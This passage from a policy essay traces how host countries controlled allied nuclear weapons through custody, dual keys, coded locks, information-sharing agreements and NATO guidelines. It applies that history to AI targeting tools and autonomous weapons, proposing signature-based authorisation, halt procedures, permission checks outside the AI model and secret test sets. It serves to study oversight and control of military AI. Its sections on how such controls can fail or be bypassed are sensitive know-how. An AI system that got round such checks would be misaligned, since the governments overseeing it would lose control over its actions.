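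The terms could also be written into the software. Maven's operators could add a rule that never offers a Fairford bomber for a target outside the approved categories, and record each time a commander overrides it. This would apply the host's limit at machine speed, without a British officer having to read anything, and would give auditors a list to sample from. The rule would work only if targets were labelled correctly, and the one at Minab was not. To check that the list was complete, the host would need a separate count, such as its own tally of bombers that left with weapons and returned without them. The screens at Fairford hid the loading from the public, but there was no technical reason to hide it from the Royal Air Force, which owns the airfield.

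A host can approve categories of targets for an autonomous weapon but cannot review each target before launch, because the targets have not been selected when the weapon leaves the base. The bombers that circled over Iraq in 2003 also took off without selected targets, but a controller and a crew still had to agree on each attack. A host that agrees to the launch of a loitering munition, and to limits on its search, can review afterwards what the weapon hit if it has the sensor record that led to the attack. A drone that returns to base brings this record back, but a munition that explodes on its target destroys the record unless it has already transmitted it. A host could make that transmission a condition of launch.

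## Dual keys and other physical controls

At Fairford the British government had to trust the Americans to stay within its terms. A few nuclear weapons required less trust from the host, because they would not fire until people from both countries had acted. Governments developed this arrangement gradually, starting with who guarded the warheads.

### Custody

The United States first used custody, the physical possession of a weapon, to restrain its own armed forces. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, senior defence officials pressed President Truman to transfer the atomic bombs from the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, to the armed services. Truman refused, explaining that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and needed different treatment from rifles and cannon (quoted in Burr, 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). He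 later relaxed the rule of civilian custody.

In December 1957 NATO applied the same idea to allies. The allies could have their own missiles and aircraft, but American troops would guard the warheads in Europe and the United States would hand them over only in wartime. American law left little alternative to this arrangement. General Maxwell Taylor, in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21*, advised that Congress did not believe a president could transfer nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime without a treaty or the approval of both houses.

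In practice, custody could be weak. Members of the congressional committee on atomic energy toured NATO bases in late 1960. In a closed session in September 1962, their chairman, Chet Holifield, described what they had found as "token custody", according to a transcript published by the National Security Archive. At one base, the officers relied on commercial telephone lines to reach SACEUR in Paris.

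Custody protected the United States against its allies. A host that feared what the United States itself might do needed something else.

### Two keys for Thor

Britain obtained a dual key in February 1958, when it agreed to take 60 American Thor missiles, each with a range of 1,500 miles and a warhead nearly a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the Labour opposition was attacking the government over its lack of control of American nuclear forces in Britain. The government asked for a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over any further missiles that might go to American bases. The agreement made launching a matter for joint decision, as the 1952 formula had for bombers, and the dual key was a physical means of enforcing this.

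The Royal Air Force manned the missiles, and American officers kept control of the warheads. Orders came separately from the American bomber command and the Air Ministry in London. A launch took 15 minutes. The crew checked the target data, raised the missile, fuelled it and switched it to internal power. The two officers turned their keys only after these steps were done and authenticated codes had arrived. The British key launched the missile and the American key armed the warhead. Commanders could hold the countdown at eight minutes, before fuelling, or at two minutes.

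The need for speed soon weakened American custody. Under the first plan, the warheads would have stayed in storage and the missiles would have taken 24 to 57 hours to prepare. British intelligence expected at most 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 officials decided to leave the warheads on the missiles. Secretary of State Christian Herter was told that under this arrangement "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". Britain held the other key and could claim custody as plausibly as the United States.

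A dual key also requires only that someone from each country act, even if that person's government has decided nothing. Sir Kenneth Cross, who led RAF Bomber Command during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, recalled trying repeatedly to reach the Air Ministry and getting no response, but his senior staff officer remembered continuous contact. If Cross was right, the commander above the British key holders spent the crisis without instructions from London.

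### Italy asks for the rest

Italy accepted 30 Jupiter missiles with a dual key, under the command of SACEUR rather than the American bomber command. By 1961 the United States was also storing other nuclear weapons in Italy, and the Italians wanted to know how many there were and to have the same say over them.

In a July 1961 cable, published by the National Security Archive, the State Department told its embassy in Rome to resist a separate understanding with Italy. It argued that such an understanding would be unprecedented and that other allies might ask for one. They might then demand physical controls to make such promises effective, which could slow NATO down in an emergency. Washington offered instead to add that commanders would use the weapons under SACEUR's procedures and in line with NATO plans.

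Ambassador Reinhardt thought this was a mistake. In a September 1961 cable, also in the National Security Archive, he pointed out that Italy had let weapons in on informal arrangements, had accepted those at the Aviano air base without even informal approval, and had never asked about quantities. American refusals were now making the Italians suspect that the United States planned to store more weapons than Italy's defence required. Italy also had leverage, because the draft agreement required its consent to the location of the stocks, and it could keep the numbers down by limiting storage space. General Norstad, the SACEUR, believed the United States could not legitimately deny Italy's request for a say over the weapons' use, though he preferred the word "consultation" to "agreement".

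Italy and the United States exchanged notes on 13 January 1962, preserved in a despatch from the American Embassy, Rome, *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements* (1962). The notes provided that a decision to use the weapons would be taken "only in agreement with" both governments, in the light of circumstances at the time and of their obligations under Article 5. Harold Macmillan had proposed almost the same qualification for Thor four years earlier. Italy would also learn the number of weapons through its military authorities.

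Italy extended its right of consent to the other weapons, but without the key. Majnemer, in *A Nuclear Veto?*, notes that only the Jupiters had a physical dual key, and they left in 1963. Without a key, Italy's means of enforcing a refusal today depend on whose aircraft would deliver the bombs. Italian aircraft would deliver the estimated 10 to 15 American bombs at Ghedi air base, so Rome could order its pilots not to fly. American aircraft would deliver the 20 to 30 at Aviano, and to stop them Italy might have to obstruct its ally on the runway or in the air.

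### Coded locks

President Kennedy was meanwhile worried about the weapons that allies held under American custody. According to the National Security Archive, he halted further deliveries until plans for locks were under way. By May 1962 he had decided to resume deliveries (*White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962)). On 6 June he ordered coded locks for all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The locks became known as permissive action links.

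The order, The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memorandum by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner listed four purposes a lock might serve, each technically harder than the one before: stopping a deranged individual, meeting the legal and political requirements of American control, preventing soldiers from firing without authority in a crisis or in battle, and making a seized weapon useless. He thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from firing without authority, but making a seized weapon useless needed further work. Equipping every weapon would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

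The effect of the lock depended on who held the code. If a distant headquarters held it, the weapon would not work until headquarters sent the code. If the American officer guarding the weapon held it, the weapon was as ready as it would have been without the lock, which added little to the control the officer already had.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the main objection to locks at the same September 1962 session of Holifield's committee. He said communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and he did not want American troops holding weapons they could not use because an enemy had destroyed a headquarters. Holifield wanted locks only where foreign forces might get at the weapons, because locks on American ships could cause delay for no benefit.

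Permissive action links prevent anyone, including the host country, from using the weapons without American authorization, but they do not restrict the United States. By Majnemer's account, about 100 American bombs in five NATO countries carry them today. A host that wants to stop an American attack still has to rely on its own pilots, its airspace or a written promise.

### Why the jointly owned fleet failed

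Some European governments feared instead that an American president might hesitate to fire in Europe's defence, because after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach American cities. A second key did not address this fear, because its holder could block a launch but could not fire alone.

The Multilateral Force was supposed to meet this fear. Several NATO members would jointly own a fleet of ships armed with Polaris missiles and staff it with crews of mixed nationality. The allies could not agree on who would decide whether to fire. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr suggested that all 15 members decide by consensus in peacetime and that five of them decide by majority vote in war. Under that rule, three countries without nuclear weapons could outvote the United States and Britain. If Washington kept its veto, the Europeans would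 still depend on an American president. *No Annihilation Without Representation* records that NATO gave up on a "hardware solution" by the mid-1960s. In December 1966 the alliance created the Nuclear Planning Group to give its members more discussion of nuclear policy.

### Cruise missiles in 1983

The dual key returned to British politics with the American cruise missiles, which American crews would man, whereas RAF crews had manned Thor. On 8 March 1983 a Cabinet committee considered moving from "joint decision" to "joint control" and decided against it. Ministers thought that asking for a key would imply that Britain had lost confidence in the Americans, and that Italy, which was also receiving the missiles, would then want one too. West Germany could not follow because its domestic politics ruled out "even an indirect share in control" over weapons that could hit the Soviet Union.

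The first of these reasons concerned appearances, and the others concerned the rest of the alliance. None of them implied that a second key would not work. Thatcher's government preferred to rely on the president's word, which would leave Britain no worse off unless a president broke it.

Host countries also had a less formal kind of control over the missiles. Crews could fire them from inside the base, but NATO preferred to drive the launchers out to designated firing areas, where they would be harder to destroy. That required help from the host's authorities, so a 1985 US Senate committee report described the hosts as having "an effective potential veto". Using it would have been awkward, because the host would have had to obstruct its ally's convoys during a crisis. If a nuclear attack seemed imminent, SACEUR could also send the launchers out without asking the host.

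No war tested any of these controls, but the reasons they were practical are fairly clear. The 60 Thors stood in groups of three on 20 sites, few enough to keep an officer from each country close to every one. Every launch depended on a single step, when someone turned a key. The lock and the missile changed little from year to year. Both allies had people on site, so each could see for itself that its key was still needed.

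### Keys for autonomous weapons

The key to an autonomous weapon would have to control its activation. The simplest version would be a physical part that the weapon cannot work without. The host would keep this part and issue it before each mission, and would not need to understand any software. This arrangement might suit a handful of large uncrewed vessels. For thousands of small drones, the host would have to lock the launchers or storage containers instead.

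A physical part can't control a weapon once it has left, so most proposals rely on electronic permission. The most detailed is Burak Oktenli's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer*, in Geopolitical Monitor. Each country would sign orders digitally with its own secret key, and the weapon would act only on an order with enough valid signatures. Intercepting a confirmed incoming threat would need one signature. Attacks on types of target the partners had vetted in advance would need an agreed number, and attacks on anything else could require every partner to sign, giving each a veto.

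In Oktenli's example of a patrol by the United States, Japan, India and Australia, two signatures out of four are enough for an attack on a vetted target, so the Americans and Australians could approve one without Japan or India. Knorr's formula had the same feature, although in Oktenli's scheme the partners would have approved the type of target beforehand. A host that wants the equivalent of a Thor key has to insist that its own signature is always required. It also has to insist on being counted as a partner, since the scheme gives signatures to countries that take part in an operation, and Britain provided airfields for the American bombing of Iran without taking part in it.

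Permission can also be limited geographically. A host could sign an authorization covering only one stretch of sea, and the weapon would treat itself as unauthorized if it were outside that area or could not confirm its position. The host could often check afterwards by radar whether the weapon had stayed inside.

### The strictest ally's rule, and a common way to stop

Allies that share a system may disagree about how much it should do without human approval. One may require an officer to authorise each attack, another may let the machine attack by itself inside a pre-approved box, and a third may treat the same attack as routine self-defence. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, proposes that a shared system apply the most restrictive threshold any participant has declared, so in this example an officer would have to authorise the attack. The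 system would also log which threshold it had applied. This would matter afterwards because responsibility might lie with the country that owned the weapon, the country whose sensors found the target, or the commander who configured the network.

This proposal would give a cautious ally far more influence than consultation does, and it would cause no delay because the ally has stated its view in advance. But the rule applies only to shared systems, so a powerful ally that finds it too strict can fly the mission alone, as the United States did with its stealth aircraft over Kosovo. The rule would work best where the powerful ally needs the others' equipment or sensors, or where the cautious ally is also the host and can refuse to let missions outside the shared system use its bases.

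Oktenli also suggests, in the Global Security Review, a common and tested procedure for halting any coalition system, whichever country it belongs to. The AUKUS navies have already controlled one another's uncrewed craft, so a shared halt would not be a large technical step. NATO's plan for autonomous systems calls for regular exercises, where allies could rehearse it. Unlike the Thor key, a halt procedure would give a host a way to stop some weapons after launch. Nobody could recall a ballistic missile, but a drone that is still searching for a target can often be stopped.

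### Objections

Lemnitzer's worry about communications applies to all of these controls. At sea, links often drop out, and an enemy will try to jam them. Under Oktenli's design, a weapon that loses contact falls back to the most conservative action its standing permission allows, and it needs fresh authorisation once contact returns. This is safe for the host but a disadvantage for the commander, since an enemy that jams the link also disables some of the weapons. The allies could reduce this disadvantage by letting a signed permission last for several hours. They would then be making Wiesner's choice about where to hold the code, and the longer the permission lasts, the less control the host has.

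Delay is a more serious problem for defence. In 1963 the Canadian prime minister, Lester Pearson, negotiated joint authorisation for American nuclear warheads on Canadian soil, which were there to destroy Soviet bombers. The Canadian military objected that two keys suited "offensive weapons", whereas air defence weapons would be needed when the enemy was already overhead. The agreement required consultation only "where practical", and in 1965 the two governments listed emergencies in which the commander could act without Canadian approval. Oktenli's single signature for interceptions follows the same logic, and a host under missile attack would surely accept it. But the scope of this exception depends on what counts as defence, and in 2026 Britain described attacks on missile depots in Iran as defensive. The allies should therefore limit the exception to objects already in flight towards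 them.

Engineers also change software far more often than anyone changed the lock on a bomb. Oktenli, in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, recommends putting the permission check outside the AI model, ideally in separate hardware, and having it stop the weapon whenever authorisation is missing. The check can then stay the same while the model changes, and nobody has to inspect the model. This protects against an update that might weaken the lock, but not against one that changes what the weapon attacks once it is unlocked. Each signature should therefore cover only one version of the software. Frequent updates would then require frequent requests to the host, which the deploying state would probably resent.

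A host that cannot read the code can still test the lock by withholding its signature in a trial and seeing whether the weapon arms, but no number of trials will prove that the owner has kept no other way of arming it. Oktenli's scheme would stop one ally from forging another's signature. The deploying state or its contractor would still build the device that checks the signatures, though, which adds to the doubt. The host could ask to build that device itself, but most deploying states would refuse to put a foreign component in a weapon. With Thor, the RAF had the advantage of operating the whole missile. The nearest substitute would be for the host's technicians to help maintain the weapons on its territory. The host would learn more this way than from signatures alone.

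### AI decision tools have no firing moment

A tool like Maven runs all the time, so a host that locked it whenever it might contribute to an attack would have to keep it locked permanently, even when the same output was supporting air defence.

The host can still cut off the data feeds it supplies, which is a physical control because the host owns the equipment. But cutting a feed may also deprive its own forces of data, especially as NATO (2026) wants allies' digital systems to work together more closely. A threat to cut a feed is probably most useful when the two governments are negotiating the terms for using that feed.

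Access settings are another possible control. Those that already limit what each Maven user sees could also block staff at a base in the host country from the targeting functions, or admit only named people. But the deploying state manages the American accounts, so this would resemble a permissive action link more than a dual key. Such settings can exclude an ally far more easily than they can restrain the system's owner.

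The approval step is the closest equivalent to the lock in a dual-key system. When a commander approves a strike by a unit based in the host country, the software could wait for one of the host's officers to approve it too, and cancel the order if none did within a set time. This would give the host the veto that Britain reportedly wanted over B-52 targets in 1999. The two governments would have to agree on what an approver must check. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three different official formulas for human judgement among Australia's coalition partners. A NATO-linked research centre, NATO C2COE (2025), was still asking at which points in the process a person is needed.

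An RAF officer with a Thor key expected to turn it at most once, but an officer approving strikes from a busy base might handle hundreds of requests a day. That officer would soon approve them out of habit unless each came with evidence worth reading.

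## What a host must know before it can be consulted

A host government needs enough evidence to judge what its ally proposes, just as an officer needs evidence to approve a strike. If it knows only what the ally chooses to mention, it can only trust the ally or guess. It will probably agree to everything or, like New Zealand in 1985, refuse whatever it cannot check. Consultation is meaningful only if the host can learn facts that could change its answer. In the first years of the nuclear age, American law kept most such facts from allies.

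### From a ban to a list

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in the summer of 1946, when few of its members had heard of the Quebec Agreement. The Act restricted information about making and using atomic weapons and producing their fuel, which it called restricted data. Officials could not exchange information with other countries even about industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards existed. The Act made no exception for Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Much of the ban was still in force in January 1952, when Truman and Churchill published the formula of joint decision. The British prime minister therefore had a say over attacks with weapons that American officials could legally tell him very little about.

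Congress replaced the Act in 1954. The president could now authorise the Department of Defense to share restricted data with allies for making defence plans, training people to use atomic weapons and defend against them, and judging what an enemy could do with its atomic weapons. NATO's members signed a matching agreement in Paris in June 1955, which the UK Foreign Office published as *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* (1956). Allies could learn a weapon's size, weight and shape, its yield (explosive power) and effects, and the systems that would deliver it. The United States still withheld information about design and manufacture, along with any of the permitted facts that its officials judged would reveal something important about the nuclear components.

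Under the 1955 agreement, an allied planner could work out how much a bomb would destroy without learning how to build one. But the agreement's three purposes all concerned fighting with the weapons, and the United States decided which information was "necessary" for them. Nothing obliged it to reveal how many weapons it kept in an ally's country or when a president might use them, so Italy had no right under the agreement to an answer when it asked about quantities in 1961.

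In 1958 Congress amended the law again and in effect divided the allies into two classes. An ally that had made substantial progress in developing its own nuclear weapons could receive design information, and only Britain qualified. Others could receive non-nuclear parts of weapons systems and the information they needed to fit American warheads to their own aircraft and missiles. West Germany signed such an agreement in 1959 (United Nations, 1960). Under it, each government could withhold anything that it thought posed an "unreasonable risk" to its security. Congress held a closed hearing on a similar agreement with Belgium, and the published record, US Congress' *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1962), omits the classified parts.

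A second NATO agreement, signed in June 1964, replaced the first. Its full text is in Likumi.lv's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*, on a Latvian legal website. The United States could now give information directly to member states as well as to NATO, and could do so to help them develop delivery systems. An annex listed 13 kinds of information. According to the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen Staten die partij zijn bij het Noordatlantisch Verdrag* (2020), they included:

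- the numbers, locations, types and yields of weapons available to NATO, and how forces armed, secured and controlled them
- the weapons' effects, including the criteria for estimating damage and casualties
- their safety features, and what salvage crews would need to know after an accident
- the expected results of the American strategic air offensive, as far as these would influence NATO's planning.

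Information about military reactors and naval propulsion stayed off limits, and the agreement transferred no weapons or parts. It also let the United States limit who saw any item. Washington "may make available" the items listed, so an ally could cite the list in a request but could not insist. An ally's voters could not use the list to press their government either, because NATO kept it secret until 10 May 2000, according to an American status record of the treaty, *Agreement Between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*.

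The agreement set up a thorough system for inspecting the allies. By 31 March each year, every recipient had to list the American atomic documents it had received and who had them, and certify that someone had physically counted them. NATO officials inspected each recipient at least once a year and sent the reports to the United States. No one inspected the weapons to check whether the American figures were true. The United States also gave no warranty for how others used its information.

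### What McNamara told the allies at Athens

An ally could know the yield of every American bomb on its soil and still not know how the United States meant to use them. On 5 May 1962, Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, explained this to NATO's ministers at a secret session in Athens. According to the declassified text, he described studies of a hypothetical general war in 1966. If the Soviet Union attacked only military targets, about 25 million Americans might die, and somewhat fewer Europeans. If it also attacked cities and industry, the estimates rose to 75 million Americans and 115 million Europeans.

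McNamara argued from these figures that the alliance should aim at Soviet forces and hold back enough weapons to threaten Soviet cities, giving Moscow a reason to spare Western ones. He argued that a small national force aimed at cities could ruin this plan by provoking the attacks it was meant to prevent, so one authority had to direct all the alliance's nuclear forces. He also wanted the Europeans to strengthen their conventional forces so that NATO would not have to answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons. At the same meeting, the United States committed Polaris submarines to the alliance, and the ministers adopted procedures on the role of nuclear weapons, later known as the Athens Guidelines (NATO).

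The allies had never heard so much about American nuclear strategy, but they weren't persuaded. France kept building the kind of force McNamara had dismissed. That summer he made the same case publicly in the "No Cities" speech (1962) and irritated the British government, which had its own nuclear bombers. He then had to explain that the criticism did not apply to Britain, because the British already planned their bombers' targets with the Americans. European governments were also slow to pay for larger conventional forces. McNamara (1963), in *NATO Ministerial Meeting Remarks by Secretary McNamara*, updated ministers on American missiles, bombers and tactical weapons, and again reproached them for spending too little.

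McNamara chose the figures to support a policy, and the allies could not rerun the studies, but they could still use the figures to disagree. Attacks on cities would triple American deaths but more than quadruple European ones, so a European minister had good reason to ask how confident the Americans were that Moscow would spare cities. Before the Athens meeting, a minister could have raised this doubt but could not have said how many lives depended on it.

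### What a host would need to know about an AI system

A host consulted about a targeting tool or an autonomous weapon needs to know how it performs and how the ally uses it. NATO's planners similarly needed to know the yields of nuclear weapons, and at Athens McNamara told allies how the United States planned to use them. Six items cover most of what a host needs to know.

| What the host needs to know | Who holds it | What blocks disclosure |
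|---|---|---|
| Purpose: which decisions the system makes or supports, and against what kinds of target | The deploying state's commanders | Classification, because the answer reveals war plans |
| Test conditions: terrain, weather, sensors, enemy decoys | Military test offices and the contractor | Classification, because gaps in testing show an enemy where to hide; company secrecy |
| Error rates in each condition: targets missed and objects wrongly labelled | The same offices; for combat, possibly nobody | Classification; missing records |
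| Human check: who approves, what they see, how long they take, how often they refuse | The units, and the software's logs | Classification, and reluctance to reveal hasty checks |
| Data: what trained the model and what feeds it now | The contractor, intelligence agencies, and the host for its own feeds | Company secrecy; promises to other countries that supplied intelligence |
| Last update: what changed and how the new version performed | The contractor, then the military office that manages the software | Company secrecy; export rules; sheer number of updates |

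Export rules affect the technical items most. American regulations control technical data about a weapon much as they control the weapon. A company engineer who explains a targeting model to a foreign officer may therefore need a government licence, even at a base in the officer's own country. Since September 2024 the United States has exempted much of its defence trade with Britain and Australia, but Germany, Italy and Japan do not have that exemption.

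Company secrecy had little effect on the nuclear agreements because the American government owned the information about its bombs. It may not own, or even have seen, a commercial model's training data. Allies that want this information have to press the supplier for it through a contract, and NATO is poorly placed to do that. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's command for modernising its forces, told Politico that Europe has no viable alternative to Palantir's battlefield software, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*.

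The human check is the easiest item to disclose, because the average time an officer spends on a proposed target and the share of proposals that officers reject reveal no source code or trade secrets. A host could reasonably ask for these two numbers first. They would not prove that the checks were good, but an average of 20 seconds with almost no rejections would strongly suggest that they were poor.

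Sometimes the deploying state itself does not know whether it used AI. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) describes American air strikes in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior American official had spoken of using AI to help identify the targets, yet Central Command could not later say whether its forces had done so. A state cannot keep a promise to inform its host if it does not record when it uses AI. Such records are possible, since the American agency that analyses satellite imagery now puts a standard label on intelligence products that AI has generated.

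### One accuracy figure and its conditions

The Independent also reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. Snow, dense foliage and decoys cause trouble too. American officials gave the figure to Bloomberg, apparently for its February 2024 report on Maven, so it is nearly three years old and current models are probably much better. The figure also comes without the details a host would most want, such as which objects the officials had in mind, which sensor took the pictures, and whether "accuracy" referred to missed targets or false ones.

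A host should not accept a single average accuracy number. A model that its makers tested over green fields in summer could do well there and badly in the desert where the host's ally plans to use it. If the host received only the average, it would misunderstand the system it was consenting to.

A model's labels can be much less reliable in one area than in another, even if its error rates are the same in both. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of missile launchers and mistakes 1 percent of ordinary lorries for launchers. In a military zone with 10 launchers and 100 lorries, it will on average mark 9 launchers and 1 lorry, so 90 percent of its labels will be right. Near a city with 10 launchers and 10,000 lorries, it will on average mark 9 launchers and 100 lorries, so only about 8 percent will be right. A host therefore needs to know how often the model misses targets, how often it mistakes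 harmless objects for targets, and roughly how many harmless objects are in the area where its ally will use it.

### Data that allies supply

Information also flows from the host to its ally. AI tools need large amounts of data, and *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* warned in 2020 that states are often reluctant to share sensitive information even with partners. A host has good reason to share some anyway, because it usually has the best maps of its own territory and knows which buildings are schools or clinics. In a war on its soil, this data would be among the most useful things it could provide, since it could correct errors that its ally would not notice.

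A host may not know what happened to its data after sending them. The 1964 agreement offers some useful precedents, because the United States had the same worry about its atomic secrets. Recipients could use the information only for NATO's plans and delivery systems, and had to account for every document once a year. A host could ask for similar protection, with the deploying state using the host's data only for agreed functions and reporting each year which models it had trained on them. Accounting for data would be harder than accounting for documents. An official can find and destroy a document, but nobody can easily remove a set of images from a model already trained on them. The host should therefore settle, before sending any data, whether its ally may train models on them.

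NATO has begun building the channels for such exchanges. *NATO's thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in September Amazon's cloud business became the first provider approved to handle sensitive data for all the alliance's members. On 25 November Pierre Vandier presented the 32 allies with a plan for a "combat cloud", meant to be operational in 2027, according to *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (La Lettre, 2026).

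Vandier said that month that outdated security policies limit the allies' ability to share classified information and so hold back NATO's use of AI. Sputnik reported his remarks in *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026), citing the newsletter Rapporteur. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in showing NATO in difficulty, but Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, made much the same complaint on the record in May. Wentling (2026) reports in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* that Lynch told a conference in Colorado that members share commercial data through exceptions and workarounds. Lynch wanted new classification guides, contracts and rules on release.

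Lynch thinks AI makes this harder because allies must also ask "whose model to use on what training data", with what assumptions and what threshold of confidence. In Lynch's example, two members train image-analysis models on different pictures, with different labelling rules, and send the same NATO commander contradictory reports. Lynch was describing a risk and cited no actual clash. The example comes from *NATO sees a governance race in military AI*, Developments Today's summary of a Breaking Defense report.

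A contradiction between allies' models could be useful to a host. If its own model labels a building a warehouse and its ally's model labels it a missile depot, the host has a specific reason to ask for the evidence. Lynch proposes a common model and interface for the whole alliance, which would make reports easier to compare but would remove this check, since every ally would then make the same mistakes. The allies could instead standardise the documents that accompany a model and let members build their own.

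### Whether a nuclear-style sharing law would help

A law like that of 1954 would replace Lynch's workarounds with a list of what officials may share. The nuclear agreements let allies learn what a weapon did while its design stayed secret, and this approach also suits AI because a host can judge a targeting model by its purpose, tests and errors without seeing its code. But performance is more sensitive information for AI than it was for bombs. An enemy who learned that a model fails in snow or confuses decoys with launchers could exploit that the same day, while knowing a warhead's yield would do little to help an enemy weaken it. The deploying state would therefore have a legitimate reason to show error rates to only a few cleared officials in the host government.

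Information about nuclear weapons also stayed accurate for years. A bomb of a given type had much the same yield ten years later, so a yearly report was enough. The categories of 1964 have lasted well enough that Finland joined the agreement in 2024, according to Verdragenbank's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*. If a contractor updates a model every month, an error rate reported once a year is out of date for eleven months. Each NATO agreement also took about nine months to enter into force because every member had to accept it, while NATO bought its version of Maven in six months.

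A sharing law for AI should therefore specify the categories of information to be shared and require a new report whenever a change to the system affects them. It should also require sharing, which the nuclear laws only permitted. The 1964 agreement required governments to write its security rules into every contract that gave a private firm access to atomic information. Governments could use contracts in the same way to require AI suppliers to release test results to allies that host their systems.

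The host would still depend on the deploying state or its contractor for reports on every update, but it could check some of them with its own test. It would collect, say, 2,000 labelled images from the region that concerns it and keep them secret. The deploying state would run each new version of the model on these images in a room where both governments had staff, and the host would see the score but not the model. In a test of that size, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 87 percent would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Both sides could record a digital fingerprint of the version tested, so that auditors could later confirm that forces had used the same one.

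Repeated use would gradually leak the images to the contractor, so the host would have to replace some of them regularly. The test would work for software that labels objects, because a lorry either is or is not a launcher. It would work much less well for the large language models now inside Maven, which summarise intelligence and propose courses of action, because two competent officers may disagree about the right answer.

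## Rules agreed in advance and the bodies that write them

A country that hosts an ally's nuclear weapons will have little influence if it first raises objections while crews are fuelling the missiles, even if it knows exactly how the weapons perform. NATO's solution was for the allies to agree in peacetime on principles for using nuclear weapons. In a war, the nuclear power would still decide, after hearing the others if there was time. John Foster Dulles gave the reason in April 1954, when he told the North Atlantic Council that the United States would consult its allies, but that the consultation must not itself endanger them. He said they should therefore seek "understanding in advance" about what to do in various circumstances.

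The allies took eight years to write down any rules, and until then they could not agree on who would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, senior officers drafting NATO's strategy in 1954 wanted the declaration of a general alert to authorise their use automatically, but the final text left the question out. In 1960 General Adolf Heusinger, West Germany's most senior officer, believed that NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe needed the unanimous approval of the North Atlantic Council. Others thought that American commanders already had permission to use the weapons if attacked.

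In May 1961 the United States invited the allies to suggest a better system and mentioned "general guidelines" as one possibility. Dirk Stikker, NATO's secretary general, proposed either weighted voting or letting a small group of members decide. The United States rejected both ideas, so the allies settled for guidelines.

### The three cases of 1962

Ministers approved the Athens Guidelines in May 1962, at the meeting where McNamara gave his secret speech. The guidelines promised a different amount of consultation in each of three situations.

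| What the Soviet Union does | What the allies can expect |
|---|---|
| Attacks NATO with nuclear weapons | Possibilities for consultation are "extremely limited" |
| Launches a large-scale conventional attack | Consultation is "anticipated" |
| Attacks in a more ambiguous way, but conventional forces cannot hold it back | The decision to use nuclear weapons is "subject to prior consultation" in the Council |

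The promise to consult becomes firmer as the attack becomes less clear. A government under nuclear attack has little to discuss, but one whose ally wants to answer a border incursion with a nuclear weapon has a great deal to discuss and probably more time. Even the firmest promise applied only "if time permits", as Secretary of State William Rogers reminded President Nixon in *The State of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue* (1969). The nuclear power would judge whether there was time, and a 1985 US Senate committee report concluded that consultation was not mandatory.

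The guidelines also did not explain how the Council would reach a decision. A Pentagon analysis of July 1962 called the process "obscure". General Maxwell Taylor told President Kennedy that releasing the weapons to SACEUR and deciding to use them were separate steps, and that nobody had officially defined how the Council would take the second. General Norstad, as SACEUR, thought the Council would decide once the president had released the weapons, but later hinted that he would have spoken to the countries concerned one by one. His successor, General Lemnitzer, was asked during a 1966 exercise what he did with requests to use nuclear weapons, and said he put them on the secretary general's desk.

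The public learned even less. The Athens communiqué, reproduced in NATO's anniversary document collection *Nuclear Planning Group*, announced special procedures for exchanging information about nuclear weapons and referred to "various circumstances" in which NATO might use them, but did not list the three cases.

### How the Nuclear Planning Group works

After the plan for a jointly owned fleet failed, West Germany still wanted a voice in nuclear policy. Thomas Hughes judged in a State Department intelligence paper that Germany knew a new demand for "hardware" would win little support from other Europeans and would provoke France. In May 1965 McNamara proposed that a special committee of defence ministers study how the allies could take a greater part in nuclear policy and consultation. On its recommendation, NATO created two permanent bodies in December 1966: a committee open to every member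 and the smaller Nuclear Planning Group, which did the detailed work.

The Nuclear Planning Group first met in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, it had seven members at a time. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and other countries took turns in the remaining three for a year each. The rotation ended in 1979, and every NATO member except France now belongs. The group usually meets at defence minister level and decides by consensus. Diplomats from the national delegations prepare its meetings, and senior officials from the capitals advise it through the High Level Group, which the United States chairs. Chairing the High Level Group gives Washington a good deal of influence over what reaches the ministers. NATO (2026) reports that the High Level Group met in May to prepare the ministers' June session.

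The group was once fairly open about its work. Alberque notes in *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués* that the ministers published a communiqué after every meeting from 1967 until June 2007, and that these included key decisions on matters such as atomic demolition munitions.

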